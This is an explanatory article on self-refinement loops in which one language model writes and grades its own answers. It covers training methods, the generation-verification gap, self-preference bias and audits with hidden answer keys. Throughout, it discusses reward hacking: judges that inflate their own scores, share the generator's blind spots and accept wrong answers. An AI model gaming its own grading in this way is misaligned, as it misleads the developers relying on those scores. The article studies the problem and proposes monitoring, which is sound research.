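# Self-refinement loops in which one trainable model both writes and grades

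## How one model comes to write and grade its own work

In a self-refinement loop, a language model writes an answer, judges it and then improves it. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine what it writes. A same-model loop uses a single set of weights for both writing and judging, and the developer switches between the two by changing the prompt. The model is called the generator when it writes or revises, and the judge when it criticises or scores.

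*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop for editing college application essays. One OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) acted as both judge and writer, under separate prompts. The judge used a marking guide covering grammar, depth, detail and style. It listed strengths and weaknesses, suggested changes, and gave scores from 1 to 10. The writer received the essay, comments and scores, and wrote a new version, which went back to the judge. The cycle ran five times. People wrote the first drafts, but in most loops the model writes those too, in reply to a user's request.

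Each turn of the cycle therefore produces a draft, a critique, a self-score and a revision. The self-score is the grade the model gives its own answer, used as a proxy for the answer's quality, which nobody has measured.

### Where the output goes

The simplest loop feeds the critique into the next draft and then discards it. The weights don't change, so the model has learned nothing when the conversation ends. The essay experiment worked this way, as does Self-Refine, the best-known method of this kind.

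A developer can also keep the revisions and train the generator on them. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a version in which the generator criticises its own solutions, corrects them and trains on the corrections, with no reference solution at any step. After this training, the model got some things right on the first draft that it used to fix on a second pass. Its first drafts, before any feedback, were right 29.8% of the time, compared with 23.7% for a model trained to convergence by ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

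The results can also train both roles. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), a model that acts step by step in simulated households, science tasks and a web shop writes itself guidance before each action, and the same guidance then serves as a reward in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a similar approach at much larger scale. For tasks that no simple program can check, one network writes the answers and scores them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both the writing and the scoring.

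### Why developers want this, and when it began

Much of the attraction of using one model for both jobs is that it can save money, time and memory. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to earn high predicted scores. The comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and the usual algorithm holds four models in memory at once, by the count of Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. DeepSeek reports that its combined writer and judge needed only a minimal set of human annotations.

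The other motive is to train models on work that people struggle to grade. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that human preference data may cap a reward model at human level, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the generator. Few people can assess a long proof or a large program, so a judge that improved along with the writer would be very useful for such work, provided its grades stayed accurate.

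The idea developed between 2022 and 2024. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, had a model criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, but a separate, fixed model still supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. In 2023, Self-Refine ran the cycle of criticism and revision using only prompts. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues had the model in training supply its own rewards, and updated it between rounds. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, classifies this as coupling the reward to the generator while people still design the tasks. DeepSeek later used the arrangement in a flagship model, DeepSeek-V4.

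### What shared weights do

The same model, with weights $\theta$, writes and grades answers using different prompts. As the generator, it takes a request $x$ and draws an answer $y$ from the distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{writing prompt})$. As the judge, it draws a verdict $v$ from $\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y, \text{judging prompt})$.

Now suppose training moves the weights by a small step $\eta g$, where $g$ is a direction that improves the answers and $\eta$ is the step size. The log-probability of a given verdict then changes by approximately

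$$\eta \, g \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y, \text{judging prompt}).$$

Training the model to write better leaves its verdict unchanged only if the direction in weight space that improves writing is at right angles to the direction that changes the verdict. There is little reason to expect that, because writing and judging draw on the same vocabulary, facts and reasoning steps. In practice, nobody can train the writer without also changing the judge. A developer who wants the judge to stay the same has to keep a copy of the old weights.

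Experiments disagree on whether the model becomes a better judge. Yuan and colleagues added no new judging examples after the first round, yet their model's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems did not improve its ability to check its own solutions, but training it to check them also made it better at solving problems.

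Putting several roles in one model can also weaken them. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) trained a single model that handles both images and text to play three roles, each with its own prompt. All three roles improved, but in the later part of training the critic's final verdicts were right 62.91% of the time, compared with 65.96% for its initial verdicts. Models with separate updates also specialised more.

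There is also evidence against the simplest worry, that a model that learns to write in a certain style will learn to reward that style. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training. Their stories became more predictable, by 24 to 25 percent per token in one family. When the same models judged pairs of stories, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point, with an upper bound of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. However, the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order. Training can therefore change a model's judging in unexpected ways, which a developer has to measure.

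### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation. The developer collects example answers and adjusts the weights to make them more probable, by maximising

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(w_k \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})\right],$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens of the answer $y$, in order. In a same-model loop the examples are the model's own revisions, or the drafts it scored highest. Every token in an example gets equal weight, so an error that survives the revision receives the same reinforcement as the correct lines around it.

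Preference training works from comparisons. A preference pair consists of a request, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$; in a loop, the self-scores decide which is which. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference copy of it, and measures how much more probable an answer is under the model than under the copy:

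$$h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser, with both measured against the reference. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the largest updates.

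The model learns only from which of two answers scored higher, and a coarse judge often gives both the same score. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model grade its own answers from 1 to 10. The grades clustered around 7 and 8, and the two answers tied in 42.78% of pairs, leaving no preferred answer to learn from.

Policy-gradient methods use the scores themselves. The model samples an answer, and the update raises or lowers that answer's probability in proportion to how much better or worse than expected it scored. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets its expectation from a group of $G$ answers to the same request. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

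$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of answer $i$ then gets a push of that sign and size, within limits on how far one update can move it. The reward can come from the judge, or from a plain count: *Co-RL* (2026) describes methods that pay 1 for matching the majority answer among the model's own samples and 0 otherwise.

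If a model gives four of its own answers scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5, the mean is 7, the standard deviation is about 1.41, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding a point to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. DPO is also unaffected, because adding a point to both answers keeps their order. Uniform score inflation therefore does not harm training, at least until the scores bunch at the top of the scale and the differences between them disappear. Inflation does harm training when it raises the scores of some kind of bad answer more than those of good answers.

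Developers often add a brake. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference copy's, and the KL penalty subtracts it from the reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. Several recent training recipes drop the KL penalty, including those for the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral. The penalty is not a reliable safeguard even when developers keep it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that the divergence measures distance without regard to direction, so a model can pick up a score-raising habit such as flattery with very little increase in KL. In a same-model loop, the penalty also puts no direct limit on the judge, because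 it normally compares the answers the current and starting models would write, not the grades they would give.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to make any of this cheaper. The developer freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction, so that the model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a correction of rank 16, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. The correction, or adapter, comes off again, which gives back the original model. This makes it easy to keep a fixed judge next to a changing generator, or to start afresh each round. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) does the latter: each generation trains a new adapter from the untouched base model on all the data so far, so the generations pass on data and not altered weights.

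### Reward hacking when the judge shares the weights

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. This is a very strong condition because, across all possible randomised behaviours, it holds only if the stand-in or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is no use for training.

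That result concerns what could happen under any amount of optimisation, which is much broader than what developers worry about. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition of hacking should require the stand-in to be reasonable to begin with, because training on an unrelated score is expected to fail. The definition also needs a threshold of true reward below which the outcome counts as hacking. For the essay loop, Pan and colleagues used a simpler measure, how far the judge's scores diverged from those of human graders with the same marking guide. That loop changes no weights, but repeatedly revising an essay to raise an imperfect judge's score is already a form of optimisation.

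Training against a separate reward model can go wrong in the same way. A same-model loop has two further problems. The first is visible in what the loop maximises, the average self-score:

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[s_\theta(x,y)\right].$$

The weights $\theta$ determine both the answers and the grades. With a fixed reward model, $S$ can rise only if the answers change. Here it can also rise because the model has started giving higher grades to the same answers.

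Some developers freeze the judge for this reason. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for chemistry, keeps the judge's weights fixed because a shifting reward can make it unclear which behaviour earned the reward. Stranges and Yang compared a fixed judge with one that changed during training. They used an OpenAI model to grade each trained version against the untrained model. The version with the fixed judge won 52.0% of comparisons and the version with the changing judge won 51.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A version trained with a judge that graded at random won 49.9%, so there was little effect for the test to detect under either design.

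In contrast, *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* found that guidance distilled in advance into a separate model gave unstable or short-lived gains, while guidance that developed together with the agent kept helping. Freezing a judge prevents it from drifting, but it can become less able to grade the answers as they change.

Freezing the weights does not solve the second problem, because a judge that starts from the generator's weights also starts with the generator's errors. Pan and colleagues suggest that this happened with their essays. Because one model fills both roles, both are prone to the same shortcuts, and the revisions drift towards text that both misjudge. Wang and colleagues claim more broadly that when generators and judges adapt to each other, they often develop shared blind spots, meaning errors that the generator makes and the judge misses, instead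 of removing them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong. A judge that catches 90% of the wrong answers lets 2 through. But if half of the wrong answers come from a false belief that the judge shares, it lets those 10 through even if it catches all the others, and training then treats them as good work. The same judge might look excellent when it grades another model's answers, because that model makes different mistakes.

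## Testing the model as a judge before the loop starts

Because the judge may share the generator's errors, a developer has to test it on the kind of answers it will grade in the loop. The test needs questions with known correct answers, and it takes far less compute than a training run. It should show whether the judge can pick out the model's better answers and how many wrong ones it accepts.

### The generation–verification gap

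Training on selected answers makes the model more likely to give some of the answers it already gives. This can improve the model only if the answers the judge selects are better than the model's average answer. This difference in quality is called the generation–verification gap.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a formal definition. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to question $x$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average quality of a generator $\pi$ is

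$$Q(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[u(x,y)\right].$$

The judge gives each answer a score $s(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Reweighting the generator's answers gives a new distribution,

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w\big(s(x,y)\big),$$

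and the gap is

$$\text{gap} = Q(\pi_w) - Q(\pi).$$

The developer then trains the model to imitate $\pi_w$. If the imitation falls short by at most $\varepsilon$, the model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. Before training, the developer can therefore estimate the benefit of a round by sampling many answers to each question, having the model judge them, and comparing the accepted answers with the full set.

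A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point, even with a perfect judge. To compare models, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement.

The gap takes a simple form when the judge only accepts or rejects. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $T$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate), $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate), and $p$ the share of all answers that it accepts. Then a share $aT/p$ of the accepted answers are right, and the improvement over the model's average is

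$$\frac{aT}{p} - a = \frac{a(1-a)(T-F)}{p}.$$

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this quantity verifier gain. It is positive whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. They tested it on all 144 pairings of 12 models, with one model answering until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

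When a developer pools many questions, the formula can overstate the skill of a judge that simply accepts more answers to easy questions, even though this doesn't help choose between two answers to the same hard question. The definition by Song and colleagues avoids this problem because it reweights the answers to each question separately.

### Which models and tasks show a gap

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap under nearly all judging methods, although they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew roughly in line with the logarithm of pre-training compute, provided the judge reasoned before scoring. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

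The task mattered at least as much as model size. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every size of the Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes much the same knowledge as producing it. On 4-by-4 Sudoku, only the largest models had a gap, although checking a finished grid against the rules is easier than solving the puzzle. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles on average, and about 26% of the solutions it selected were right. The smaller models apparently couldn't apply a simple checking procedure reliably.

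The way the developer asks for the judgment also affects the gap. When the models scored answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Different methods made different mistakes, so combining them helped. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.65 points.

A gap measured at the start shrinks during training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training on selected answers. Accuracy gains also don't reliably show how much the judging helped. Two models gained more accuracy in the first round than their gap could explain, because training taught them to put the answer in the required format.

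Lu and colleagues extended the measurements to post-trained models, covering 37 models and nine benchmarks. The models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from another model family. Reasoning training made the Qwen3 models much better at solving problems, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers, and their gain from self-checking fell.

This seems to reverse the trend with size, but Song and colleagues studied older base models. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that any real checking took place, but the explanation is plausible because the errors left in a finished answer would be the ones that the model's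 own checks had missed.

The result on trivia also needs some qualification. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. After further training on unrelated facts, they could still recognise many facts they no longer recalled. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on old share prices and basketball scores.

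In that experiment, however, the researchers supplied the correct answer for the model to recognise. In a same-model loop, the generator has to produce it first, and if it never does, the judge has no correct answer to select, so both results can be true. Davidson and colleagues also found that models retrained on a changed fact stated the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct, which is a problem for judges of factual answers.

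### Revising without outside feedback

Many loops ask the model to correct an answer, which is a different task from choosing among several. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and redo their answers without telling them whether those answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

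Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tasks. Huang and colleagues attributed the gains to using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right. With this stopping rule, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K.

They found two other flaws in the earlier comparisons. The first was a poor initial prompt. When they moved the full instructions for a constrained-writing task into the first request, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The second was that the methods being compared used different amounts of compute. With nine responses each, debate between copies of a model reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over independent answers reached 88.2%.

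Accurate models have a particular difficulty here, which Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses in a formula. If $a$ is the accuracy before revision, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

Revision improves accuracy only if $r/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy before revision, $r$ is the fraction of wrong answers the model fixes, and $h$ is the fraction of right answers it spoils. At 95.5% accuracy, $r$ has to be more than 21 times $h$.

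In one of Zhang's test cases, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, got 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right. On review, it fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) but made 31 of its right answers wrong (2.5%). It ended with four fewer correct answers because it had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. About half of its first attempts hit the limit on reasoning length, so the model might do better with a higher limit.

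Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Zhang compared five revision prompts on the yes/no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, and prompts that pushed the model to change its answer lowered it more.

Some gains in the same study were very large. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K, even though it changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. It had started at only 17.4%, so it had many wrong answers to fix. That low score may also be partly due to how the first answer was requested, which is the flaw Huang and colleagues had found in the writing task.

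Newer models can improve their answers without outside help when the answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true/false values that satisfy a formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. The models changed right answers to wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases.

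The gains were smaller where checking was harder. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues compared each revision with a single first answer, so their results don't show whether a vote over several samples would have done as well with the same compute.

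Reasoning models now do much of this correction within their first answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. All the models sometimes recovered, including those without special reasoning training, but only DeepSeek's R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing ability. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that training directly on checking made even small models much better at judging their own solutions, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions.

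*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that, over repeated rounds of checking, models became less able to recognise the correct answers still in the loop. This is partly expected, because the answers that were easy to recognise had already left. Overall, the models still corrected more answers than they made wrong, but a gain in the first round doesn't guarantee one in the fifth.

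### Whether models favour their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) distinguishes self-preference, where a model rates its own text above text by other models or people, from self-recognition, where it can tell which text is its own. A model can show self-preference without self-recognition, but in the paper's experiments with news summaries the two rose together. If recognising its own text made a model more generous, a same-model loop would be the worst place to use it as a judge, because every answer there is its own.

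A model that prefers its own answers may do so because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could establish which answer was right. Each of 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

For strong models, the objection is mostly correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. The second figure is more worrying for a loop, because the judge is there to catch the model's own errors.

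A judge that favours its own wrong answer to a question might have favoured any model's wrong answer to it. To test this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how strongly the judge still favoured the replacement. Self-preference is how much more strongly the judge favours its own answer than the replacement.

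Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the effect that earlier methods had measured. The remaining effect was often larger in bigger models. For Qwen2.5-72B, 20 of 54 points remained on mathematics and 19 of 62 on a broad knowledge test. The mathematics result comes from only 20 questions. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less than those of other models. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that result depends on its judgment.

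The two studies also disagree about whether reasoning before giving a verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found the effect inconsistent, and some Qwen models got worse.

Most of the apparent self-preference therefore came from poor judgment on questions that the model couldn't answer. In a same-model loop, a wrong answer does as much harm in training when the judge accepts it through ignorance as when it accepts it through favouritism. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own, and that resemblance is closest when a model grades itself. A developer should therefore measure the full false-positive rate on the model's own answers, not only the part caused by favouritism.

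### Auditing the judge with a hidden answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an audit that tests the model as a judge before the loop starts. The model answers a set of questions, and the judge accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the correct one. The developer then compares the verdicts with a hidden answer key. The developer never uses the key in prompts or rewards, and takes the training questions from a separate set.

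The main result is the judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let $M$ be the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects, so that $M = 1 - T$. The accepted answers consist of the right ones that the judge didn't reject and the wrong ones that it let through:

$$p = a(1-M) + (1-a)F.$$

Subtracting the accuracy $a$ from both sides gives

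$$p - a = (1-a)F - aM.$$

The gap is therefore $(1-a)F - aM$, where $a$ is the accuracy, $F$ is the judge's false-positive rate and $M$ is its false-negative rate. The gap can't exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong, because a judge can overstate the number of right answers only by accepting wrong ones.

In Zhou's main example, Qwen3-4B answered 1,319 GSM8K questions in a format that suppressed its written reasoning. Zhou did this on purpose, to keep accuracy low. The accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate 0.651 and the true-positive rate about 0.964, which makes the false-negative rate 0.036. The pass rate is then

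$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 \approx 0.716,$$

and the gap is

$$0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 \approx 0.51.$$

Converted into approximate numbers of answers, the rates look like this:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 266 | 679 | 945 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 364 | 374 |
| Total | 276 | 1,043 | 1,319 |

The judge accepted 72% of the answers when only 21% were right, and nearly three quarters of the answers it accepted were wrong. The gap between the share accepted and the share right could grow to at most 79.1 percentage points, and it reached about 74 when Zhou trained the model on the judge's verdicts.

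This judge would have passed the test for verifier gain. Its acceptance rate was 0.313 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and 28% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 21% of all answers. A loop can't improve without a positive generation–verification gap, but a positive gap doesn't make the judge safe to train against.

To compare set-ups quickly, Zhou proposes a risk score, which is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. It equals the false-positive rate before training multiplied by $1-a$, which here is $0.651 \times 0.791 \approx 0.51$.

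The risk score identifies some of the large differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers before training, and its gap grew less during training. The score is less reliable for close comparisons. Among the four sizes of Qwen3 that Zhou tested, the 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score, about 0.30, yet it ended with the second-largest gap, 0.62. The score only measures how often the judge accepts wrong answers before training, and training can teach the generator to write wrong answers that the judge will accept. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to train, although a high one is a good reason to stop.

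The ceiling depends on both the model and how it answers. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, it got 83.6% right on a varied set of similar problems, which lowered the ceiling to 0.164. An audit should therefore match the loop's answer format and difficulty, and the developer should repeat it whenever the questions get harder.

A poor judge can also have a gap near zero. Suppose that 80% of answers are right, and that the judge rejects 10% of the right ones and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. Each kind of error amounts to 8% of all answers, so the judge still accepts 80% of answers and the gap is zero. Training on the accepted answers would still reinforce the 40% of wrong answers that the judge accepted.

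### What to record before and during a run

For that reason a single headline number isn't enough. A developer should record at least these six measures before training starts and again after every round:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of answers the judge accepts | Rises faster than accuracy |
| Accuracy | Share of answers that match the hidden key | Stays flat or falls |
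| False-positive rate | Share of wrong answers the judge accepts | Rises |
| Discrimination | True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | Falls towards zero |
| Length | Average number of tokens, and share of answers cut off at the limit | Shifts clearly in either direction |
| Entropy | Average of $-\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$ over the possible next tokens $v$ | Falls steadily |

Monitoring should flag both increases and decreases in answer length. In Zhou's training experiments, the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average with a Qwen3 model, while a Gemma model's outputs became longer in the runs that went wrong.

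Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It falls when the model keeps writing the same thing. Song and colleagues instead measured the loss of variety by the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers was right. After rounds of self-training, this share rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The model was right more often on a single try, but it had lost some of the rare correct answers that a judge might have found. Their measure requires an answer key, whereas a developer can compute entropy on any prompt.

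A saved copy of the starting judge helps explain a rise in the pass rate. If the new judge grades a fixed set of old answers higher than the saved judge does, the grading has become more lenient. If the saved judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers from the new generator than from the old one, the generator has become better at producing errors that pass.

The audit must include enough wrong answers, which are harder to collect from an accurate model. The 95% margin of error on the false-positive rate $F$ is about $1.96\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of wrong answers. With 90 wrong answers and a false-positive rate of 65%, the margin is about 10 points. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 mistakes on 1,000 questions, so the margin is about 14 points if its false-positive rate is 50%. Auditing such a model requires a larger or harder set of questions.

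The key also stops being a fair test once the developer uses it to choose which version of the model to keep. The gains that Huang and colleagues traced to correct answers arose similarly. It is reasonable to use the key to warn of problems, but the developer then needs a second set of questions that nobody has looked at for the final measurement.

### Tasks with no answer key

Essays, advice and research plans have no single correct answer to match. Zhou leaves such tasks to future work and suggests running tests and having the judge commit to a marking guide in advance.

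For programs, tests can replace the answer key, and every measure in the audit still means the same thing. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write solutions to recent programming problems and ran them against hidden tests, which about 30% passed. When the same model judged the programs, it accepted 44.5% of the failing ones, which gave a gap of 0.275 before any training.

For prose, the most direct replacement is to have people grade a random sample with the same marking guide, without seeing the self-scores. Grade inflation is then the average self-score minus the average human score. To save on human grading, researchers have used other models instead. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts the combined verdict of several strong models from the self-score. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) relies on comparisons with several reference models.

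A panel of models costs much less than human graders, but all its members can be wrong about the same answer. In Zhou's audit of mathematics answers, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 44% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers before any training. A developer who relies on a panel should first compare its verdicts with a small set of human grades, and repeat the comparison during the run because the generator's errors will change.

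A developer can also take answers that people have approved, insert a known mistake into each, and count how many the judge still accepts. This gives a false-positive rate even for long texts, but the rate is probably too low because the inserted mistakes are not the ones that the model makes by itself and is most likely to miss.

Some open-ended work has parts that a person or a program can verify. Chen and colleagues give the example of a persuasive essay, which makes factual claims as well as arguments. Checking those claims measures only part of the essay's quality, but if the model's self-score rises while more of the claims turn out to be false, the developer has good grounds to stop the run.

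## Revising by prompt, without training

The loop takes the least compute when it runs entirely by prompt, with the model's weights fixed. All the experiments below ran it this way, so when a self-score drifted away from true quality, the cause was the text that each role read or the rule for choosing which draft to keep. These experiments can't show what training would add.

### The Self-Refine procedure

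Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the standard version. It needs one model and three prompts, each with a few worked examples:

1. The model receives the request $x$ and writes a first draft, $y_0$.
2. The model receives the request and the current draft $y_t$, and writes feedback, $f_t$.
3. If the feedback contains a signal to stop, or the loop has reached its limit (at most four rounds), the loop returns $y_t$.
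4. Otherwise the model receives the request with all the drafts and feedback so far, writes $y_{t+1}$, and goes back to step 2.

The judge sees only the current draft, while the writer sees the whole history, which is there to stop it repeating old mistakes.

A developer can show the judge what counts as good work through examples, as here, or through a written marking guide, and can ask it for comments, a score or both. Madaan and colleagues asked for comments that named a specific phrase and a specific change, which made a large difference on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. When it sped up programs, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

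A score doesn't identify what to fix in a draft, but it can be used to decide when to stop revising and which draft to keep. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) reports that a loop without these decisions produced longer answers that were not consistently better, because it kept bad revisions along with good ones.

Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. The largest gain was in dialogue, where evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised reply to its first one in 74.6% of comparisons. Mathematics scores hardly improved (92.9% to 93.1% for GPT-4), and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Some of the other gains may be smaller than they look. GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45% on writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given words, but Huang and colleagues later found that a better first prompt removed the benefit on this kind of task.

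Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases in which revision had failed. Most failures came from the feedback, which put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed a bad fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues designed their loop for college application essays differently. Both the writer and the judge received the marking guide, and two sample essays with scores helped calibrate the grading. The judge was prompted to suggest improvements even if the essay was good. Each revision replaced the previous essay regardless of its score, and the loop always ran all five rounds.

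The experiment started from 23 essays that people had written by 2019. Each essay went through four versions of the loop, which differed in how much history the two roles saw. This produced 92 sequences of six essays for GPT-3.5 and 92 for GPT-4.

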